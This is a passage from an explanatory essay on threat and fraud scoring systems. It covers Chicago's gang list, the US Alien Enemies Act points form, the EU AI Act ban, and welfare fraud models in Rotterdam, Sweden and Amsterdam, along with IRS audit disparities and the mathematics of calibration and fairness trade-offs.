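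Anyone arrested in the previous four years received a score, and by July 2018 the list had 399,412 people on it. It could include a driver arrested for speeding but not someone who had been shot and never arrested. Some officers greatly overestimated how many people on the list were gang members. About 16 per cent of those scored were confirmed members, but one district commander put the figure at about 95 per cent, and an intelligence officer thought it was everyone. In March 2015, officers began mentioning the scores in arrest reports, which other agencies could read. Chicago shut the programme down in November 2019.

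### The case for a short list

A small number of people are involved in much of a city's violence. In a news report reproduced by the AI Incident Database, the sociologist Andrew Papachristos, whose research inspired Chicago's list, argued that such a tool might be useful for this reason. He later distanced himself from the list, partly because he worried that police would use it to predict who would become a shooter.

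Chicago's figures support his point. About 18,000 people were linked to a murder victim through arrests. They made up less than 1 per cent of the population but 17 per cent of those murdered in the year of the RAND study. The researchers estimated that a person on the list was 233 times as likely to be murdered as the average resident, but more than 99 per cent of the people on it were not murdered that year. Violence can be concentrated in a small group even when no one can tell which members it will involve.

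Later versions may have been more accurate. The developers reported that 29 per cent of their 400 highest scorers were involved in gun violence within 18 months, while in the pilot 6.8 per cent of the people listed were shot or arrested for a shooting within 12 months. But neither RAND nor the police evaluated the second to fifth versions. If the 29 per cent includes arrests, officers who used the list to find suspects would also have made its predictions look more accurate.

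Even an inaccurate list could be useful if it led only to offers of job training or help in leaving a gang. Saunders and colleagues cite a review of "focused deterrence" programmes, which single out small groups of active offenders, and describe the effect on violence as promising. But police and community workers chose those offenders by hand, so the results don't show that a computer-generated list would work as well.

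### Eight points for gang membership

In March 2025, President Donald Trump invoked the Alien Enemies Act, a wartime law from 1798, against members of Tren de Aragua, a Venezuelan gang. The Justice Department's *Guidance for Implementing the Alien Enemies Act* (2025) told officers to identify members with a point sheet called the "Alien Enemy Validation Guide". The process was manual. An officer filled in the form, and a supervisor reviewed and signed it. Under the guidance, the person had no right to a hearing or an appeal.

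Sarabia Roman (2025), in *Declaration of Oscar Sarabia Roman*, submitted the form to a federal court on behalf of detainees. It lists 20 signals, worth between 2 and 10 points each, including:

| Signal | Points |
|---|---|
| Conviction for gang-related activity | 10 |
| Telling an officer that one is a member or associate | 10 |
| Court records, such as an indictment, that name the person as a member | 5 |
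| Police or intelligence report that names the person as a member | 4 |
| Tattoos denoting membership or loyalty | 4 |
| Logos, drawings or clothing known to indicate allegiance | 4 |
| Group photos with two or more known members | 2 |
| Living with known members | 2 |

Anyone with 8 points or more counted as a member. For someone with 6 or 7, officers had to consult a supervisor and government lawyers before deciding. Officers were not to validate anyone with 5 or fewer as a member at that time, though they could still start ordinary deportation proceedings.

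A tattoo and an item of clothing are together worth 8 points, almost as much as a conviction. As a safeguard, the officer must consult a supervisor and lawyers if every point comes from symbols or associations, even if the total is 8 or more. But if police have recorded a man as a member in a report because of his tattoo, the tattoo and the report are also worth 8 points together, and the safeguard doesn't apply because the report belongs to a different category. The form doesn't require officers to check whether two signals come from the same source.

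The value of a tattoo as evidence also depends on how common it is among innocent Venezuelans, since the form applied only to Venezuelan citizens. A 2023 Border Patrol note in the same court filing lists tattoos that might indicate gang membership, such as trains and stars on the shoulders. It describes Chicago Bulls clothing and tattoos of clocks and roses as typical of Venezuelan culture and not a definite sign of membership. An officer who counted them anyway would mistake signs with a common cause, being Venezuelan, for evidence of gang membership.

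The US government flew 238 Venezuelans it described as gang members to a prison in El Salvador. Asked about the evidence, White House press secretary Karoline Leavitt said officials used "a litany of criteria" (Aspen Public Radio, 2025). Bloomberg Government's *Trump Suffers New Setback on Use of Wartime Deportation Law* reported that another spokeswoman said the president had lawfully used his authority to remove terrorists. CBS News found that many of those sent to El Salvador had no criminal record. Someone with no criminal record could still be in a gang, but without the completed forms, nobody outside the government can tell how many of the men were false alarms.

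The later rulings concerned hearings and the president's authority more than the points. According to *The End of the Alien Enemies*, by the law professor Vladeck, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled in April 2025 that detainees must have notice and a chance to go to court before removal. In September, a panel of three appeals judges held that the gang's activities were not an "invasion" or "predatory incursion", so the president could not use the act against it. The full appeals court set that decision aside, then dismissed the case in August 2026 because the government had by then deported the three named detainees under ordinary immigration law. There is therefore no binding appeals ruling on whether the proclamation was lawful, but Vladeck reports no public sign of anyone being removed under the act since 15 March 2025.

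### The European ban

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that use only profiling or personality traits to assess the risk that a person will commit a crime. Profiling here means the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone. The Act's preamble lists nationality, place of birth, debt and type of car among the characteristics that are not enough on their own. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment of whether someone was involved in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity.

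The ban, which remains in force in 2026, covers only predictions about people, so it does not apply to programs that score streets, such as PredPol. It also covers only AI, and the Act's definition of AI excludes software that just follows rules written by humans. A European version of LASER's point sheet or the Validation Guide would therefore probably be legal under Article 5, though other laws might forbid it.

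Chicago's model is a closer case. The ban covers only predictions of who will offend. The first version of the model predicted who would be murdered, although officers used the list to look for suspects, and later versions predicted both. The exception for objective facts linked to crime applies only to assessing someone's part in a particular crime, so it doesn't cover using old arrests to predict a future shooting. A police force could still argue that the prediction wasn't based "solely" on profiling if the score were only one of several reasons for an officer's decision. If that argument succeeded, the Act would probably treat the system as high-risk, making it legal but subject to requirements on data quality, accuracy and human oversight.

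## Scoring benefit claimants and taxpayers for fraud

Fraud investigators can usually find out whether a claim was correct by checking someone's bank statements, household or paperwork. Incorrect claims are also common. When the Dutch city of Rotterdam investigated welfare recipients at random, about 21 per cent had broken a rule, deliberately or not, so the base rate is far higher than in a search for terrorists. Several agencies have released their models or results, some only after years of requests, so fraud scoring is the best-measured kind of threat assessment. But an agency normally learns whether a claim was correct only for the people it investigates.

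### Rotterdam's 500 decision trees

Between 2017 and 2021, Rotterdam used a model that the consulting firm Accenture helped build to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by risk of fraud. People in the top tenth of the ranking could face an investigation, and the city investigated about 1,000 of them in an average year. Some only had to send in documents, while others had home visits in which investigators reportedly searched the laundry and counted toothbrushes.

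Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom, obtained the model after nearly two years of requests and analysed it with the magazine WIRED. Rotterdam handed over the model and its code but withheld the training data. It sent charts instead, and their source code turned out to contain that data, without names or postcodes. The journalists could therefore put any profile into the model and see its score.

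The model used 315 inputs, including age, gender, neighbourhood and the length of a person's last relationship. About 20 concerned language, and 54 were caseworkers' judgements. Some inputs were crude. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), a republished WIRED article, the model recorded only whether a caseworker had written a comment, so praise and criticism counted the same. Half the people in the data had a language code of 0, and the city didn't know what that code meant.

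Rotterdam combined the inputs with a gradient boosting machine, a tree ensemble in which each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones. The model had 500 trees, each with up to nine questions, and combined their results into a score between 0 and 1.

The article shows how the signals added up for "Sara", an invented single mother of two. It starts with a typical 30-year-old man born in Rotterdam and changes his traits step by step until his record matches hers. A higher rank means more suspicion, and anyone ranked above 27,000 is at risk of investigation.

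| Change | Places moved up | New rank |
|---|---|---|
| Typical man | – | 16,815 |
| Female | 4,542 | 21,357 |
| Has two children | 2,134 | 23,491 |
| Single after a long relationship | 3,267 | 26,758 |
| Struggling to pay bills | 1,959 | 28,717 |

The man starts more than 10,000 places below the line, and no single step moves him half that far. The steps might differ in size if taken in another order, because a decision tree's later checks can depend on the results of earlier ones. Ranks also make small differences in score look large. When Lighthouse Reports changed everyone in the training data from male to female, the average score rose by less than 0.02, so many people in the middle of the list probably have nearly the same score.

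A second invented profile, "Yusef", is a teacher from Iraq. Speaking Arabic and not Dutch moves the typical man up 3,396 places. Sharing a flat in a mostly migrant neighbourhood moves him up another 5,245, and a caseworker's doubt that he will find a job adds 3,290, which takes him to 28,746. Recent migration can lead to all of these. Lighthouse Reports also found that caseworkers often expected people who hadn't passed the Dutch language requirement to take a long time to find work, so the caseworker's doubt may partly repeat the language signal.

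This doesn't prove double counting, because boosted trees can learn that a combination is harmless, but only if they are trained on cases that represent the people they will score.

To test whole groups, the journalists made two copies of the training data that differed only in the traits being tested, then compared how many people in each copy scored above the high-risk threshold. People were 2.2 times as likely to score above it when the data gave them poor Dutch as when it gave them good Dutch. They were more than five times as likely to do so with the traits of a migrant mother as with those of a single Dutch man.

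These tests show which traits raised the scores, but not whether the higher scores were mistaken, because Rotterdam refused to release the outcomes for each group. An internal evaluation found the model only 50 per cent better than choosing people at random. If that figure refers to the share of investigations that found a violation, the precision was about 32 per cent, so roughly two in three flagged people had done nothing wrong. A flag based on 315 inputs would then have a likelihood ratio of about 1.7, which a single ordinary signal could match.

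The city accepted the main findings. Its director of income, Annemarie de Rotte, said it had released the model partly to learn from others. The city agreed that Dutch-language inputs were an unacceptable proxy for a migrant background, and said it had changed the inputs four times before suspending the model in 2021. It also defended the purpose of the checks, arguing that people who don't report a change in their circumstances can build up a large debt if nobody notices for long.

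### Outcomes known only for people under investigation

Rotterdam trained the model on 12,707 people it had already investigated. About half of them had broken a rule, compared with 21 per cent in the random checks. The city had chosen some of the 12,707 at random, but others after anonymous tips or in campaigns against particular groups, such as all the men in one postcode.

A mixture like this can make an irrelevant trait look predictive. Suppose 20 per cent of both men and women break the rules. The city checks 500 men at random and finds 100 violations. It checks 500 women after tips that are right half the time, and finds 250. In the city's files, the odds of a violation are 1 to 4 for men and 1 to 1 for women. A model trained on those files will treat being a woman as quadrupling the odds, although it makes no difference. Collecting ten times as many records in the same way would only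 make the false pattern look more certain.

Fraud records have a selective labels problem. They show outcomes only for people someone chose to investigate, and the reasons for choosing them distort the pattern. Violations can also stay hidden, since a group that nobody checks will have none on record. If the model decides whom to check next, its mistakes can feed back into the data, as with police records.

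The remedy is to check some people at random. A random check of 500 women in the example would find about 100 violations, and the false signal would disappear. Rotterdam carried out random checks, but it put the results into the same training file as those from its other checks. It could have kept the random results separate and used them to test the model.

Its file also contained only 52 people under 27, whereas Lighthouse Reports calculated that a representative file would have had about 880. Age was nevertheless the most important input, and younger people got higher scores. Even if the 52 had been a random sample and half had broken a rule, the true share in that age group could easily have been anywhere from 36 to 64 per cent.

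Random checks put many innocent people under investigation. They also work only when violations are fairly common, so a benefit agency can use them but an agency looking for terrorists can't. With a base rate of 20 per cent, 1,000 random checks will usually give an estimate within 2.5 percentage points of the true rate. With a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the same number of checks has only about a 10 per cent chance of finding even one case.

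Some benefit agencies don't use random samples. Sweden's Social Insurance Agency thought its profile for selecting employers' claims for compensation for high sick-pay costs was accurate, but *Ersättning för höga sjuklönekostnader* (2023) found the profile hard to evaluate because there were no random samples.

### What random checks showed in Sweden

The same Swedish agency used a machine-learning model on another benefit, which pays parents who stay at home with a sick child. In 2017 it investigated 5,082 applicants selected by the model and 1,047 chosen at random. A supervisory body analysed the results and concluded in 2018 that the model did not treat people equally. The agency rejected that conclusion and later refused to give journalists the data, but the supervisory body released it.

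Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden’s Suspicion Machine* used the random sample to estimate how many people in each group made mistakes, then compared these estimates with the model's selections. The table compares each group with its opposite, such as women with men.

| Group | Likelihood of selection | Likelihood of selection if the person made no mistake | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
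| Women | 1.5 times | 1.7 times | 0.93 times |
| People with a foreign background | 2.5 times | 2.4 times | 1.20 times |
| People without a university degree | 3.3 times | over 3 times | 1.19 times |
| People with below-median income | 3.0 times | over 3 times | 1.09 times |

The evidence of bias is clearest for women. In the random sample, women made no more mistakes than men, yet the model was more likely to select innocent women than innocent men, and its selections of women were more often wrong. For the other three groups the two measures conflict, because the model selected a larger share of their innocent members but its selections were right more often. The agency could cite this higher precision in its defence, but an innocent immigrant would still be more than twice as likely to be investigated as an innocent person with a Swedish background.

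All these ratios compare small risks, because the model selected only about 0.5 per cent of the 977,730 applicants. The agency kept the inputs secret, so nobody outside it can tell whether the model wrongly combined signals that share a cause or was trained on a skewed set of past cases.

The agency designed its own fairness check, which was very lenient. A group failed the first step only if its share of the people selected was at least double or at most half its share of the random sample, or differed from it by more than 30 percentage points. Lighthouse Reports calculated that the model could have selected nearly four times as many women as men and still passed. Only a group that failed went on to the second step, which compared its share of the people selected with its share of the correct selections. When the journalists ran the 2017 data through both steps, only people with higher education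 failed the first, and every group passed the second.

The agency didn't dispute the analysis. It replied that wrongly selecting someone did not disadvantage them, because a human investigator always makes the final decision, and that its models were more accurate than random selection. The models probably are more accurate, but an investigation can delay money that a family needs.

Sweden's data protection authority, IMY, began an inquiry in June 2025. According to IMY's *Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025), the agency replied in September that it had stopped using the model a little over a month earlier and had no current plans to bring it back. IMY closed the case in November without ruling on whether the model had been lawful.

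The agency told Computer Weekly that it had withdrawn the model to assess whether it complied with the EU's AI Act, and that it now receives data from employers on when parents are absent from work (*Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model*). An employer's record that a parent was at work on a day of claimed leave is much stronger evidence than a profile of the kind of parent who makes mistakes.

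Random checks can show how many claims are wrong, but not how many are dishonest. In a random sample of applications for the same benefit, the Swedish agency found that 20.2 per cent included at least one day of incorrect payment. It counted every application with two or more such days as fraud, although nobody had investigated whether the parents meant to cheat. By that definition, nearly a quarter of the incorrect applications were fraudulent. A threshold of four days would have cut that share to just over 6 per cent.

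Estimates of fraud elsewhere vary just as widely. Lighthouse Reports' *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023) notes that consulting firms, which often sell the software, put welfare fraud at close to 5 per cent of spending, while some national auditors put it at 0.2 to 0.4 per cent. Rotterdam's 21 per cent is a share of people rather than money, and it includes honest mistakes. A model trained to find any violation may mainly find people who struggle with forms. Poor Dutch would help predict such mistakes even if it had nothing to do with dishonesty.

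### Amsterdam tries to build a fair model

In 2019, Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a welfare model meant to avoid the faults of earlier systems. The model would screen new applications and send suspicious ones to investigators, which caseworkers did by hand. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find a mistake in a larger share of the cases it investigated.

Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), which republished an investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw, describes how the city built a model to score welfare applicants. Staff trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. They used only 15 inputs, such as an applicant's assets and number of recorded addresses, and left out gender, nationality and age. The model is an explainable boosting machine, which adds up a separate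 contribution from each input, so staff can see what raised a score.

The city consulted experts, its data protection officer and a council of benefit recipients and their advocates. The city dropped some inputs because of the council's objections, but in March 2022 the council called for an end to the project, arguing that the model was disproportionate when only around 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent.

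The city defined fairness as wrongly flagging the same share of applicants from every group. The model failed this measure in its first tests, in 2022. It was about 30 per cent more likely to wrongly flag applicants without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, even though it did not use nationality as an input. The city also checked its caseworkers, which few agencies do, and found that they had the opposite bias and were more likely to wrongly flag Dutch citizens and women.

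To correct the model, the data scientists changed how much weight each past case had in training. If a case had deserved an investigation, they gave it less weight when the applicant had a non-Western nationality and more when the applicant had a Western one. They did the reverse for the other cases. This weakened the link in the training data between non-Western nationality and a suspicious application. The retrained model wrongly flagged the two groups at almost the same rate, and in internal tests it was 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers.

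In 2023 the city ran a pilot on nearly 1,600 real applications, and the bias returned in the opposite direction. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, women were 22 per cent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were now more likely than non-Dutch ones. Correcting for nationality had also widened an existing gap between parents and other applicants, which the city had not checked. The model flagged more people than the old process and was hardly better at choosing cases that deserved an investigation.

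The extra flags arose because more than half of the training cases had deserved an investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7 per cent of people. The city sent anyone with a score above 0.56 to investigators. If half of the training cases had deserved an investigation, a score of 0.56 would correspond to a likelihood ratio of 1.27 (56/44). In a population with a base rate of 7 per cent, the same evidence gives a probability of only about 9 per cent. A higher threshold could have reduced the number of flags. Rotterdam's training data had a similar problem, but Rotterdam selected the highest-ranked people whatever their scores, so inflated scores did not lead to more investigations.

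Nobody has explained why the bias reversed. The model may have learned patterns that didn't hold for new applicants, and caseworkers' subjective judgements in the training data may have added to the problem. Some of the change could also be chance. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the men, a 22 per cent gap in either direction would appear about one time in seven without any real bias. If it wrongly flagged 20 per cent of the men, chance would be a much less likely explanation.

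The project manager, Paul de Koning, wanted another 12 months of testing but conceded that the city could not be sure the model did not discriminate. Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot in November 2023. He later said it would have been very hard to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". The city estimated it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on a contract with the consultancy Deloitte.

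Amsterdam then went back to its caseworkers, although its own analysis had found them biased too. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, has criticised the decision for this reason. Stopping the model was still reasonable, because it flagged more people than caseworkers did and was no better at finding mistakes. But stopping it did nothing to reduce the caseworkers' bias.

### Who gets a tax audit in the United States

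American tax data provide the best test of what random checks can reveal. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) does not record race or use it to select people for audit. Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, who included economists from the IRS and the Treasury, studied about 148 million tax returns for 2014 and 780,000 audits. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (2024), they estimated that the IRS still audits Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers.

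To measure the gap, the researchers first had to estimate each taxpayer's race. They used a form of naive Bayes with first name, surname and neighbourhood as signals. These signals are unlikely to be fully independent among people of the same race, so the researchers checked the estimated probabilities against about 2.5 million taxpayers whom they had matched to North Carolina voter records that listed race. The probabilities were roughly right.

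The researchers used the probabilities to estimate the gap in audit rates in two ways. The first weighted each audit by the probability that the taxpayer was Black, and the matched records showed that this estimate was probably too low. The second fitted a straight line between that probability and the audit rate, and its estimate was probably too high. The true gap should therefore be between 0.81 and 1.34 percentage points. The overall audit rate was 0.54 per cent.

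Much of the gap came from audits of people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a payment to workers on low and middle incomes. Among these claimants, the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.4 times the rate of others. According to the magazine Money, Black taxpayers accounted for 21 per cent of EITC claims and 43 per cent of EITC audits.

Ordinary audits could not show whether this was justified, because the IRS had chosen them using the process under study. The IRS also audits returns for research, choosing them at random within set categories of taxpayer and checking them almost line by line. Elzayn and colleagues used 71,878 of these audits from 2010 to 2014 to estimate how much tax different groups had underreported. Among EITC claimants who had underreported similar amounts, the IRS still audited Black taxpayers more often.

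The researchers then used the random audits to build their own selection models with different aims. A model designed to find the largest total of unpaid tax selected Black EITC claimants less often than others. A model designed to find only overclaimed refundable credits, which are paid even to people who owe no tax, selected them more often. The IRS says publicly that its main programme for auditing EITC claimants has the second aim.

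Suppose a plumber hides most of his income, so he underpays his tax by $7,000 and receives a $2,000 credit he shouldn't get. A grandmother wrongly claims a $3,000 credit for a child who lived with her for only five months of the year. A model that looks for overclaimed credits ranks the grandmother first, although the plumber's return costs the government three times as much. The EITC claimants who underreported the most typically had business income and were disproportionately not Black. Black claimants were more likely to break the complicated rules on claiming a child, so a model focused on credits selected more of them.

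The main cause was therefore a policy choice about which violations to look for, rather than a mistake in combining signals. But weaker prediction for Black taxpayers seems to have contributed too. The racial gap was larger than differences in overclaimed credits alone would produce, and Elzayn and colleagues found some evidence that records such as those on child custody predict violations less well for this group. They could not publish the details of the IRS's model, which are confidential.

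Checking business income takes more work than asking for proof that a child lives with a claimant, and the IRS does 94 per cent of EITC audits by letter. The researchers estimated that if the IRS did the same number of EITC audits but looked for total unpaid tax, it would spend more per audit and find more unpaid tax.

Auditing by letter also makes the outcomes less reliable, because the IRS generally rejects a claim if the claimant doesn't reply in time. An audit can therefore look successful when an honest claimant never opened the letter or couldn't get the right documents. A model trained on these results would flag people who don't answer letters as well as people who overclaim.

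The findings first appeared in a working paper in January 2023. NYU Law's *New Evidence on Racial Disparities in IRS Audit Selection* cites a news report from that February that Daniel Werfel, then the nominee to lead the IRS, had promised to report on racial disparities.

### Accusations from faulty rules and data

Michigan launched MiDAS, a system for detecting unemployment-benefit fraud, in 2013. Gilman (2026) recounts in *Code and Consequences* that it accused more than 40,000 people over two years, without any human involvement, and demanded repayment with penalties of 400 per cent. An audit later found that 93 per cent of the accusations were wrong, a precision of 7 per cent. More than a thousand people declared bankruptcy.

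Weighing weak signals better would not have fixed this, because MiDAS worked from incomplete data, made faulty calculations and did not distinguish fraud from innocent mistakes. The design of its notices also led people to admit to fraud by accident, so an innocent person's reply could seem to confirm the charge.

The Dutch childcare-benefits scandal had several causes. The Pulitzer Center article on Amsterdam reports that the government wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud over six years, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The whole cabinet resigned in 2021. Nationality was one of the risk factors, and a machine-learning model selected some of the parents for investigation, but Lighthouse Reports notes that the extent of its role remains unclear. A bad score can explain why officials investigated an innocent parent, but not why they still accused that parent of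 fraud afterwards.

The Department for Work and Pensions uses machine learning to check claims for Universal Credit, Britain's main working-age benefit. According to Computer Weekly, the department's own assessment in February 2024 found statistically significant disparities in referrals and outcomes for every protected characteristic it analysed, including age, disability, marital status and nationality. The campaign group Public Law Project obtained the assessment through a freedom-of-information request. In July 2025, civil rights groups were still criticising the department's lack of transparency about its use of AI.

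When a system handles many claims, even a very small disparity in referrals between groups can be statistically significant, so statistical significance doesn't show how many innocent people the model affected. The disparity could come from the way the model combines signals, from skewed training cases or from real differences in how often claims are wrong. Random checks of claims from each group would help separate these explanations.

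## Calibration and human review as checks on a high score

Once an agency knows the outcomes for a random sample of people, it can test whether its scores are calibrated. It sorts the people into score bands, such as 0–10 per cent and 10–20 per cent, and compares the average score in each band with the share who turned out to be threats. If the average score in a band is 80 per cent but only 30 per cent of the people are threats, the scores in that band are on average 50 percentage points too high.

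The usual summary of these gaps is the expected calibration error (ECE), an average weighted by the number of people in each band:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |s_b − o_b|

Here n_b is the number of people in band b, N is the total number of people, s_b is the average score in the band and o_b is the share of people in the band who are threats. A low ECE doesn't show that a system can find threats, because an agency could get an ECE of zero by giving everyone the base rate as their score.

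### A good average with a bad top end

In threat assessment, nearly everyone gets a very low score, and the agency acts only on the few people with the highest scores. The ECE gives those few almost no weight. The table shows what would happen if the designer in the migrant example used naive Bayes to score all one million people.

| Signals | Score | People | Real threats | Share who are threats |
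|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% | 739,000 | 1 | 0.0001% |
| 1 | 0.003% | 206,000 | 8 | 0.004% |
| 2 | 0.06% | 37,700 | 23 | 0.06% |
| 3 | 1.3% | 12,600 | 35 | 0.3% |
| 4 | 21% | 3,900 | 26 | 0.7% |
| 5 | 85% | 520 | 8 | 1.5% |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is only 0.14 percentage points because the scores are almost exactly right for the 98 per cent of people with two signals or fewer. The score for people with all five signals is 83 points too high, but there are so few of them that this adds 0.04 points to the ECE.

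A random sample could easily miss the problem too. Among 10,000 people chosen at random, about five would have all five signals, and probably none of them would be a threat. The agency would learn more by checking people with high scores. If the score of 85 per cent were right, the chance of finding no threats among ten of these people would be less than 1 in 100 million. At the true rate of 1.5 per cent, the chance is 86 per cent. Ten checks are therefore enough to show that the score is badly wrong, if a check can establish whether someone is a threat.

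Finding the correct score takes many more cases. Even if the agency checked all 520 people and found eight threats, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the share who are threats would run from about 0.7 to 3 per cent.

If the agency does this and replaces the 85 per cent with 1.5 per cent, the new score will be right on average but still far too high for the recent migrants and far too low for everyone else. *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* (2026) describes more generally how a calibrated model can underestimate outcomes in one group and make up for it by overestimating them elsewhere.

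### Correcting the scores group by group

Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, proposed a stricter standard called multicalibration, which requires scores to be calibrated within every group on a long list. The groups can overlap and need not be defined by traits such as race. The list might include every group that shares some combination of four recorded facts.

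Their algorithm starts with any set of scores and repeats a simple correction:

1. Pick a group from the list and a narrow range of scores.
2. Compare the average score of the group's members in that range with the share of them who are threats.
3. If the gap is larger than a chosen tolerance, shift all their scores by the size of the gap.
4. Continue until no group has a gap larger than the tolerance, going back over earlier groups, because a shift in one can upset another that overlaps with it.

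In the migrant example, the algorithm could start with the 520 people who now score 1.5 per cent. It would find that only 0.08 per cent of the migrants among them are threats, so it would lower the migrants' scores by 1.4 points. It would then find that 96 per cent of the others are threats, so it would raise their scores by almost 95 points.

The process must end, because every shift makes the scores more accurate. If a share q of the population has scores that are wrong by d on average, shifting them by d reduces the mean squared error by q × d². The error can't fall below zero, so only a limited number of shifts larger than the tolerance are possible. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that, for the same reason, applying multicalibration to any existing model reduces its accuracy very little, if at all, and that if it changes the scores a lot, they become more accurate.

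The guarantee depends on the tolerance, α. The definition lets one set aside a share α of each group. Among the rest, the average probability for people with the same score must be within α of that score. With α at 2 per cent, the scores in the table pass this test for the population as a whole, because only 0.4 per cent of people have four or five signals and one can set them all aside. They fail for recent migrants, because nearly 9 per cent of that group have four or five signals. Multicalibration would therefore catch an error that ordinary calibration with the same tolerance would miss.

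### Small groups and rare threats

But a tolerance of 2 per cent is far too loose when threats are rare. A system that gave everyone a score of zero would pass the calibration check in any group where fewer than 2 per cent are threats, yet never catch anyone. A useful tolerance would have to be close to the base rate, which is 0.01 per cent in the migrant example.

Such a small tolerance may require an enormous number of cases with known outcomes. The number that Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove to be sufficient grows in proportion to

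log(number of groups) / (α^5.5 × γ^1.5)

where γ is the smallest group's share of the population. Adding groups is cheap, since going from a thousand groups to a million only doubles the number of cases. But halving the tolerance multiplies it by 45. This is an upper limit, and better methods may need fewer cases, but no method can learn much about people who hardly ever appear in the data. Only about eight non-migrants in a million have all five signals, so an agency would need outcomes for more than a million randomly chosen people to expect even ten of them.

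The algorithm also can't correct the scores of a group that the records don't identify, such as recent migrants if the agency has no data on migration. And if the recorded outcomes are biased, as arrest records may be, it will calibrate the scores to those outcomes.

The way researchers now measure the problem can also hide errors in small groups. The definition in *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026) weights each gap by the share of the whole population it affects. By this measure, the migrants' error in the table is about 0.0014 on a scale from 0 to 1, which looks negligible even though hundreds of them have a score of 85 per cent. An agency should therefore also report the gap within each group at the scores where it acts.

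*Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) presents a way to estimate and correct calibration error using only weak labels, which give incomplete or indirect information about outcomes. In a test on artificial data, quadrupling the sample roughly halved the error in the estimates. But the researchers knew exactly how the labels had become weak, and an agency usually won't know this if it sees outcomes only for people it chose to investigate.

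Populations also change after a model is built, as may have happened in Amsterdam's welfare pilot. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) reports that multicalibrated models have performed well despite such changes in several studies, including some that used health surveys. It adds that researchers do not yet know in general how far the guarantees extend to a new population.

Calibrating scores within groups still treats the groups differently in some respects. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) observes that groups whose outcomes are harder to predict tend to get less extreme scores, so fewer of their members are among the highest scorers. In the migrant example, no migrant would score above 0.08 per cent after the correction. The system would stop flagging innocent migrants, but it would also miss all five migrants who are threats.

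### Why equal precision can mean unequal false alarms

A system faces a stricter limit on how alike it can treat groups when their base rates differ. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2016) states this limit as a relation between the base rate (p), the precision (positive predictive value, PPV), the share of threats missed (false-negative rate, FNR), and the false-positive rate (FPR).

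In a group of N people, there are pN threats, and the system flags pN(1 − FNR) of them. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false alarms, so the number of false alarms is

pN × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV

Dividing this by the number of innocent people, (1 − p)N, gives the false-positive rate:

FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

If a system has the same precision in two groups and misses the same share of threats in both, its false-positive rate must be higher in the group with the higher base rate. The table compares two groups of 1,000 people. In each group, the system's precision is 50 per cent and it misses 40 per cent of threats.

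| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 10% | 20% |
| Threats flagged | 60 of 100 | 120 of 200 |
| Innocent people flagged | 60 of 900 | 120 of 800 |
| Precision | 50% | 50% |
| False-positive rate | 6.7% | 15% |

To lower B's false-positive rate to 6.7 per cent, the system could flag no more than 53 innocent people in B. If it still caught 120 threats, its precision in B would rise to 69 per cent, so the probability that a flagged person was a threat would differ between the groups. The system could keep the precision at 50 per cent by flagging only 53 of B's threats, but it would then miss 73 per cent of the threats in B, compared with 40 per cent in A.

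Chouldechova applied the relation to the COMPAS reoffending score. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among people in the Florida data who did not reoffend, 45 per cent of Black defendants and 23 per cent of white defendants had been rated high-risk. But a given COMPAS score corresponded to roughly the same rate of reoffending in both groups.

The recorded reoffending rates were 51 per cent for Black defendants and 39 per cent for white defendants. If COMPAS had been equally precise for both groups and had missed the same share of reoffenders in each, this difference alone would have made the false-positive rate 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. The actual ratio was about 2, mainly because COMPAS also flagged a larger share of Black reoffenders (72 per cent) than of white reoffenders (52 per cent). If police are more likely to catch Black people who reoffend, the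 true difference in reoffending could be smaller than the recorded one.

The relation doesn't justify every disparity. In the migrant example, migrants and others have the same base rate, so the formula doesn't require migrants to have more false alarms. They have more because the system misreads the signals.

### The same conflict for scores without a threshold

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a companion result that needs no threshold. They considered three conditions:

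- the scores are calibrated within each group
- innocent people have the same average score in each group
- real threats have the same average score in each group

All three can hold only if the groups have the same base rate or the system predicts perfectly. A short calculation shows why. Let x be the average score of innocent people and y the average score of threats, the same in both groups. Calibration makes the average score in a group equal to its base rate p, so

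p × y + (1 − p) × x = p, or x = [p/(1 − p)] × (1 − y)

If p differs between the groups, the same x and y can satisfy this equation for both groups only if x = 0 and y = 1, which is perfect prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that the three conditions can hold approximately only if the base rates are nearly equal or the predictions are nearly perfect. The result applies to any way of assigning scores, including human judgement.

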